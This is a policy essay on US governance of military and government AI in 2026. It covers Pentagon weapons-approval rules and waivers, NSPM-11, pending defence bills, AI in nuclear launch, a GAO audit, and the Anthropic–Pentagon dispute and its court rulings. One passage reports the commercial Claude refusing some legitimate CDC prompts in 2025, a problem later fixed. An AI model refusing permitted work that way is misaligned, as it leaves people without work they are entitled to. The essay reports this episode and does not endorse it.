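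The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for the waiver. Unlike OMB's civilian rules, it does not require written reasons or yearly recertification. With a waiver, the Army could send the drone to troops without the three signatures, but it would still have to test the drone, train its operators and have lawyers check it against the law of war.

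The directive covers stopping a weapon after approval in much less detail than approving it. Operators must be able to deactivate the weapon, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. But approvals have no expiry date, and the directive does not specifically assign any official to withdraw them. A commander who loses confidence in a weapon can stop using it in one theatre while another commander continues to use it elsewhere.

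### NSPM-11 and the rewrite due in September 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The framework that came with NSM-25 prohibited some uses of AI and set safeguards for risky ones. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

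The new memorandum demands that suppliers not disable systems in the field. It also tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is a weaker requirement than human approval before the system acts.

NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI respects civil liberties and the law "at every level of command". It prohibits agencies from using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

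There is a good case for relying on the chain of command, because armies already hold officers responsible for what their units do, and a commander in the field knows more about the situation than a committee in Washington. A separate AI authority could also leave everyone unsure whose order to follow. But a commander can answer for a system only after learning how it behaves, and may have had no part in choosing it. Command responsibility also tends to take effect after the harm, whereas the directive's reviews come before anyone uses the weapon. The chain of command and the reviews can work together, and NSPM-11 does not require the Pentagon to give up the reviews.

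NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so there is no public evidence that the three approvals, the exemptions or the waiver have changed. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so some members of Congress should find out before the public does.

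The order only roughly indicates what the update might contain. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and match the memorandum's wider policy, including its push for speed. An official could meet those terms by setting deadlines for the three reviewers or by giving their decision to commanders. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because an official could keep all three signatures and still remove many weapons from review by changing which ones count as autonomous.

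In April 2026, without public disclosure, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and that these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. This reply is compatible with the doctrine, because the passages describe a possible future and do not approve any weapon. However, they suggest that military planners expect many more requests for approval.

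### Military AI outside the weapons directive

Most of the Pentagon's AI does not need the three signatures. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed drones and vehicles, mines, and every system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion covers a lot of software that helps people decide whom to attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, describes Maven, a flagship Pentagon project that automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video so commanders can find them in near real time.

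If a program of this kind recommends forty targets, an officer accepts them all in ten minutes, and semi-autonomous missiles hit them, neither the program nor the missiles need senior review. The program is not a weapon, and the missiles struck only targets that an operator had selected. Yet the result may be close to what an autonomous weapon would have done. The arrangement would be very different if a careful officer rejected half the list, but the directive does not specify how carefully the officer must check it.

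Other rules are supposed to fill this gap. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, consistent with OMB's civilian rules where appropriate. It also called for a classified annex by the same date and standard testing methods within 120 days. Parts of those rules may never become public. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy directed the department to become an "AI first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

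Hegseth's September 2026 memo on defences against drones shows how this attitude affects an approval process. Many of these defences would qualify for the directive's exemptions, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews matter more. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should now finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. A requester who hears nothing for 30 days must alert the Secretary's office.

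The memo makes refusal more work than approval, though silence still doesn't count as approval and the rules on using the weapons are unchanged. This may be right for a base under attack by cheap drones, since delay can also kill people, and Hegseth tells commanders to weigh that risk. The same approach would be more dangerous for the tank-hunting drone, because a hurried approval could put civilians at risk.

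### What Congress has added

Congress writes most of its rules for the military into the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual policy bill. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. Members can then ask questions, hold a hearing or threaten to cut the programme's funding. They cannot prevent the waiver, and a drone could fly many missions before Congress is notified.

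The same act created two bodies for AI more generally. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models and develop a common way of evaluating them across the department. Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to consider policy for systems more advanced than those the military has now. Both could influence what officials approve later, but neither replaces the three signatures or votes on particular weapons.

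The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by putting the directive's review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon would still make the decision, but a Secretary could no longer abolish the process by signing a new directive. The strength of that protection would depend on the final wording about waivers, since a broad waiver provision could let the Deputy Secretary bypass the review much as today.

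The committee would also spell out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work against an enemy that adapts, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Despite these requirements, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

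Most of this language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate proposals. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The Arms Control Association's comparison mostly covers which uses each bill would restrict and does not describe an alternative system of approvals or waivers in any of them.

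The House bill puts more emphasis on getting AI into use. It would create a framework to speed up the security authorisation, deployment and governance of AI models on the department's shared platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It would also set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents. The Senate committee proposed its own repository for failures and near misses, so the two chambers could agree fairly easily on incident reporting. The Senate bill would also establish a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the launch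 timetable for a similar command, the Autonomous Warfare Command.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats objected to the overall level of spending and to military action against Iran. Staff began reconciling the two texts in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the leaders of the two armed services committees were about to meet and that neither chamber was likely to vote before December.

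No agreed text appears to have come out since. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill expires and the new Congress, controlled by Democrats in both chambers, has to start again. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has also said he is unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise. The Pentagon's review process could therefore remain internal policy well into 2027.

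### AI and nuclear launch

There is little law on AI and nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy does not forbid any particular system.

The framework that accompanied NSM-25 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's nuclear decision. But NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework, and the new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The classified annex could contain a replacement. If it does not, the clearest executive prohibition on this use of AI ended in June 2026, although no official had announced a wish to automate a launch.

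The Senate committee's text would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. This should be one of the easier limits for a President to accept, because it would keep the decision with a person and leave the President's authority unchanged.

AI's role in the steps before a launch decision is harder to regulate. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles, estimates where they will land and recommends a response, which the President accepts within a few minutes. A ban on AI making the launch decision would probably not apply because a human made it, even though the President had little to go on except the system's output. Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons, which would remove one part of this sequence. Banning AI from early warning would have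 drawbacks, since a better detector might identify a false alarm that tired officers had missed.

### The October 2026 audit

There is little public evidence of how the people building these systems behave in practice, and the written rules are a poor guide to it. GAO's October 2026 audit examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy. The programme has six basic tenets, covering matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A Senate committee had asked for the audit in a report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill.

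The auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department about 10 selected projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. National Public Radio's report on the audit, carried by KJZZ, describes the respondents as officials involved in building the systems. Most said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment.

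Ten projects are a very small part of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and the auditors selected them, so the results don't show that 40 per cent of all military AI departs from the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not know how it will monitor the finished system. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules, as the GAO official who directed the review told NPR. The respondents were describing their own work, which makes their favourable answers less convincing but gives some weight to the unfavourable ones, since officials had little reason to invent problems.

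The audit's findings about the Pentagon's central AI oversight office do not depend on the survey. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its Responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of February, the division in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Its working council, where different parts of the department compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

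These shortages also affect weapons. Before approving an AI weapon under Directive 3000.09, the senior officials must verify that it will be consistent with the same Responsible AI plan, and nearly half of that plan's tasks were unfinished. The chief AI office also sits on the working group that supports their reviews. The office used to report to the Deputy Secretary, but in August 2025 it moved into the research under secretary's organisation, so the officials who advise on AI risks now work for one of the people who must approve a weapon's development.

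GAO recommended that the chief AI officer give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried out either by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

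## Whether an AI supplier can limit or stop government use

Pentagon officials run the reviews of military AI, but private companies build the large language models the Pentagon uses and can attach conditions to their sale. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed two such conditions. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Two courts have since ruled differently on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses the government's terms.

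### How a contract dispute became a government-wide ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

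The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Under a contract term that permits any lawful use, a supplier can object to a use only by arguing that it is illegal, and government lawyers judge that first. The term therefore matters most where the law is permissive or silent. For example, Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a supplier that accepted the term could not use the contract to keep its model out of them.

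Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that mistakes could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and partly because Anthropic believed that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI's abilities in mind. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

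Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

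President Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

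Within hours, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, suspended the models on its shared platform. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. None of the three agencies had to find a fault in Claude before acting.

On 4 March, Anthropic received two designation letters from the Pentagon, each relying on a different statute. That morning Michael, who had just written the memo accusing Anthropic of being hostile, emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here" about the contract they were still negotiating.

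### What Anthropic could switch off

Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no means of disabling Claude or changing its behavior during a military operation, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might do either, which would have been a serious danger.

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or its main contractor. The department and outside cloud companies test it before anyone uses it in operations. Once the model is running, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what officials type into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement and persuade the department to install it.

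The two limits were therefore promises in a contract. If an officer had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans in bulk, the usage policy would not have stopped the software, and Anthropic would probably not have known. To enforce the limit, Anthropic would have had to discover the breach and then pursue a contractual remedy, and the surveillance might have ended by then. The limits gave Anthropic far less power than the veto over military operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking.

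A contractual limit still constrains officials who intend to keep their agreements, so the Pentagon's complaint has some merit. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If so, a commander facing an emergency might have had to wait for a company's permission or break the contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these usage limits.

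Suppliers can also train a model to decline certain requests before they deliver it, which requires no remote access. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. By the summer of 2026 government lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and instead argued that it might hide a flaw in a future version.

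Testing may well miss a flaw that a skilled engineer has hidden, so this risk is harder to dismiss than the first one. But the department decides when to install a new version, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

These findings apply to Claude Gov on Pentagon systems. A civilian agency that uses a model through its supplier's servers is in a weaker position than the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use.

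### The August judgment, claim by claim

Judge Lin blocked the President's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations in March, and decided the case on 27 August 2026. Her most prominent finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Amodei's statements about military AI were protected even though they arose from a contract negotiation. The government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without speaking publicly. It could not, partly because the department had worked happily with the company under Anthropic's limits, and partly because Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk.

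Anthropic's Fifth Amendment due process claim succeeded because the company had no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them before the ban. Judge Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, but the government had not shown one. She relied on an 18 August ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company without adequate warning. A warning would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about remote access.

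Anthropic also won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that are unlawful or lack a reasoned basis. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company. The designation failed because the statute behind it, section 3252, covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had also skipped steps meant to prevent hasty decisions. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

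Another claim concerned the agencies that had carried out the President's order. Federal law bars agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority, and Judge Lin ruled against nine of them on this claim, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department. Five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, won because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision. Veterans Affairs, for instance, had suspended Claude "until further guidance". An agency that paused use was therefore safer on this claim than one that halted it, but all five still lost on free speech and due process.

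Anthropic lost the claim that bears most directly on who may halt a government AI system. Under the 1952 steel seizure case, the President's power to issue an order must come from Congress or the Constitution. Anthropic argued that neither had given him power to order every agency to stop using its technology. Judge Lin ruled that the company had not carried its burden of proof. It had cited four procurement statutes and Congress's power over spending only in passing, and under *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a claim that the President exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim.

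The judge did not rule that the President has this power, and a supplier that based its case on a particular procurement law might still win. Carrying out the order was unlawful because it punished speech and was issued without due process, so the judgment leaves open whether a President could give a similar order for a legitimate reason, such as a security flaw.

Judge Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and made her March injunction permanent, as the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains. The injunction binds the agencies but not the President, who was not a party to the case. It does not require anyone to use Claude, so the Pentagon may choose another supplier and agencies may lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

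This only modestly constrains an agency that wants to stop using a model. The agency can switch because a competitor offers better terms or a lower price. It risks a legal challenge if it switches to punish criticism, but the supplier has to prove that motive, and few officials will announce it as openly as Trump and Hegseth did. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not concede that ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

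### A different statute and the opposite result

The second designation relied on section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to litigate two cases at once. The definitions in the two statutes are similar but differ in a few important words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
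| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation cancelled, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In April, the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI supplies during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three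 judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of its supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this counts as manipulating the product's design and operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority did not think "manipulate" implied a bad motive, even though it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why.

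Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority is right that motive makes little difference to a soldier whose software refuses an urgent request. But openness matters, because a commander who knows about a limit in advance can plan around it or buy something else, which is impossible with a saboteur. The majority's reading is also hard to confine, because AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Two things may still limit it. The Secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, and the majority also relied on the unresolved dispute over what the contract allowed.

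The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Judge Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process, while the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments about a designation that Hegseth made on the same day and after the same dispute.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. GSA had already restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, after the first injunction, according to the law firm Wiley's guide for contractors, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Government lawyers also told Judge Lin that military contractors could still use Claude in their commercial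 work and for other agencies under the section 3252 designation, a much narrower restriction than the one in Hegseth's post.

Both cases could still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to defend because the ruling interprets a procurement law that applies to any supplier.

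Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The request was still pending in late November. In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the final judgment in August.

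### The rule against disabling military systems

NSPM-11, issued between the first injunction and the final judgment, requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in the field without the government's approval. This requirement responds to the fear expressed in Michael's memo.

Claude Gov, as Anthropic described it in court, already met most of this requirement. The rule would require more changes for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, updates itself automatically or stops working when a licence expires. An agency could comply by keeping a working copy on government computers, testing each new version before installing it, and writing a transition period into the contract. The memorandum instructs agencies, so companies take on these duties mainly through their contracts.

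The case for this rule is stronger than the case for "any lawful use". Soldiers may depend on a system for navigation or for warning of an attack, and a company should not be able to switch it off during a dispute over payment or policy. But the rule also creates a safety risk, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault could only warn the department and wait for an official to act. The department would need someone with the authority and technical knowledge to respond quickly, which its understaffed central AI oversight office might struggle to provide.

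The wording of the no-disabling rule does not forbid usage limits, since a contract clause does not disable anything. It is less clear whether the rule covers a refusal that engineers trained into a model before delivery. The government could argue that such a refusal degrades the system, and the supplier could answer that the department tested and accepted the model as delivered. The September ruling supports the Pentagon's argument because it treats trained refusals as a possible supply chain risk.

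Suppliers also have leverage because they can withhold the next version of a model. NSPM-11's ban on disabling systems would not by itself oblige a company to keep selling. A military that keeps its copy of an old model loses nothing on the day a supplier leaves, but it may fall behind an adversary within months.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. The President and Congress, which makes rules for the armed forces, can lose elections over how they use force, but Amodei was never elected. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the military would operate under private rules that changed with each contract, and officers might need a company lawyer to tell them which lawful missions their software covered. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts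 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier becoming critical to a mission and then reserving control over lawful military uses.

This argument is persuasive about control during operations, and Anthropic did not really dispute it. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is less persuasive about terms that a supplier states before the sale. The department had worked under those terms since it began using Claude Gov, Anthropic had offered to help it leave, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from. A customer that dislikes the terms can refuse to buy, which protects elected control without calling the seller an adversary.

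Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows how its product fails. If its engineers think Claude would misidentify targets, selling it for autonomous weapons could kill soldiers and civilians, even with an assurance that the use is legal. A company may also decline to take part in something that it considers wrong and that lawmakers have not yet regulated. Businesses often turn down customers, and the government's freedom to choose its suppliers is easier to defend if suppliers can also choose their work.

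However, the two limits do not deserve the same deference. The limit on autonomous warfare rested largely on a claim about reliability, which the Pentagon could test and which might stop being true as models improve. The limit on surveillance rested much more on a judgement that existing law protects Americans too weakly. Many people would agree with that judgement, but engineers have no special authority to make it, and a company able to impose it on the government could later impose a worse one.

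Competition considerably weakens a supplier's power to limit government use. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department with AI. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety terms were "safety theater", according to an internal memo that a news site published and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described. Whether or not he was right, a company that refuses a use can withhold only its own model, while a statute would bind the department whichever model it bought.

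## Laws that forbid, permit or require notice of AI use

Statutes on government AI differ in how much control they give lawmakers. Weak ones require officials to report what they have already done, while strong ones make a use of AI illegal until lawmakers vote to allow it.

### Five kinds of legal control

Apart from its power over money, a legislature has five main tools, listed here from weakest to strongest.

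| Tool | What officials must do | What happens if lawmakers do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after the fact | Account for what they used | The use continues | Yearly inventories of federal AI |
| Prompt notice | Tell certain lawmakers within hours or days | The use continues | Notice when the Pentagon waives its weapons directive |
| Notice with a waiting period | Tell lawmakers, then wait | The use begins when the period ends | Large arms sales to other countries |
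| Condition on use | Meet a standard or avoid a forbidden purpose | The use continues within the conditions | Texas's ban on social scoring |
| Default prohibition | Obtain a law or vote that permits the use | The use stays unlawful | City ordinances on police surveillance |

Reporting requirements let people object to AI systems they might otherwise not know about, but don't by themselves stop those systems from being used. A waiting period adds a chance to bargain before use begins. Conditions on use are stronger because judges can enforce them without a new vote.

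One statute can both require notice of AI use and forbid certain uses. Since January 2026, a Texas law has required state agencies to publicly disclose how they use AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* It also forbids AI "social scoring" to grant or deny certain benefits. A Texas agency that ran the hypothetical fraud model would have to disclose it but could probably keep using it, since scoring a claim for fraud is not obviously the same as scoring a person's general conduct. The distinction would be less clear if engineers gave the model data about claimants' friends or habits, and lawmakers who rely on conditions have to anticipate such misuses when they write the law.

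Under a default prohibition, officials have to describe the system they want, so lawmakers judge a specific proposal. O'Keefe's Protected Use Cases would work this way. O'Keefe compares the structure to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps regular military forces out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly authorises their use.

### The arithmetic of inaction

Suppose Congress passes a bill to ban the fraud model and the President vetoes it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The President can therefore keep the model running with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

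Suppose instead that a law already forbids such models until Congress permits them. To use one, the President needs the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 senators and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so 41 senators can keep the model off unless the law provides a faster procedure. The Speaker of the House can also keep it off by never scheduling a vote. Members of Congress could hold the same opinions in both cases, yet the model would run only in the first.

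Two recent vetoes suggest how hard the two-thirds requirement is to meet. President Trump vetoed bills on a drinking-water project in Colorado and a tribal site in the Everglades that Congress had passed unanimously, according to KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*. The House failed to override either veto in January 2026, although no representative had opposed the Colorado bill a month earlier. That bill received 248 votes and needed 285, two-thirds of those cast that day, as Barron (2026) reported in *House Fails to Override Trump Vetoes of Colo., Fla. Projects*.

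A lopsided vote for an AI ban is weak evidence that the ban would survive a veto. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term and has overridden about 4 per cent of all vetoes since 1789. AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* explains that Republicans preferred to avoid a quarrel with the President in an election year over bills of little national significance. Members might fight harder over an AI system that frightened their voters.

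Governors have a similar advantage. In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, mainly over its burden on businesses, and later that year launched an AI pilot in state agencies by executive order, the Washington Examiner reported. Kentucky is different because its legislators can override a veto with a bare majority, so a governor's opposition doesn't raise the number of votes a ban needs. Republicans there have overridden almost every veto by the Democratic governor, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

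The President can veto a default prohibition when Congress first passes it. A President who already favours a particular AI system would probably veto it, so the best time to pass a prohibition is before such a system exists. A prohibition also restrains a President much less when the President's party controls both chambers. If Congress permits a use with no end date, the President can keep the permission in place by vetoing its repeal, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override. Lawmakers can avoid this by making each permission expire.

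It makes sense to reserve a default ban, which lasts until a vote lifts it, for AI uses where wrongly allowing the use would do more harm than delaying it. If a tool for translating letters waits a year for a vote, some people get slower service. If police build a tool that searches everyone's records for crimes, a year of use could do damage that no later vote would repair.

### Why Congress cannot cancel a deployment by resolution

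Congress used to have a simpler method, called the legislative veto. It would give the executive a power by statute and keep the right to cancel particular decisions by a resolution that never went to the President.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha to stay in the United States, but the House of Representatives voted to deport him under a statute that let one House invalidate the executive's decision by resolution (Burger's majority opinion, 1983). The Court held that this was unconstitutional because the House's action required a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President (Ballotpedia, *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*). Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but hesitated over the ruling's breadth, because Congress had put legislative vetoes in hundreds of statutes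 since the 1930s (Powell's concurrence in *INS v. Chadha*).

Congress therefore cannot pass a law that lets the House alone block an agency from deploying the fraud model. Even a unanimous resolution of both chambers against the model would have no legal force unless it also went to the President for signature or veto.

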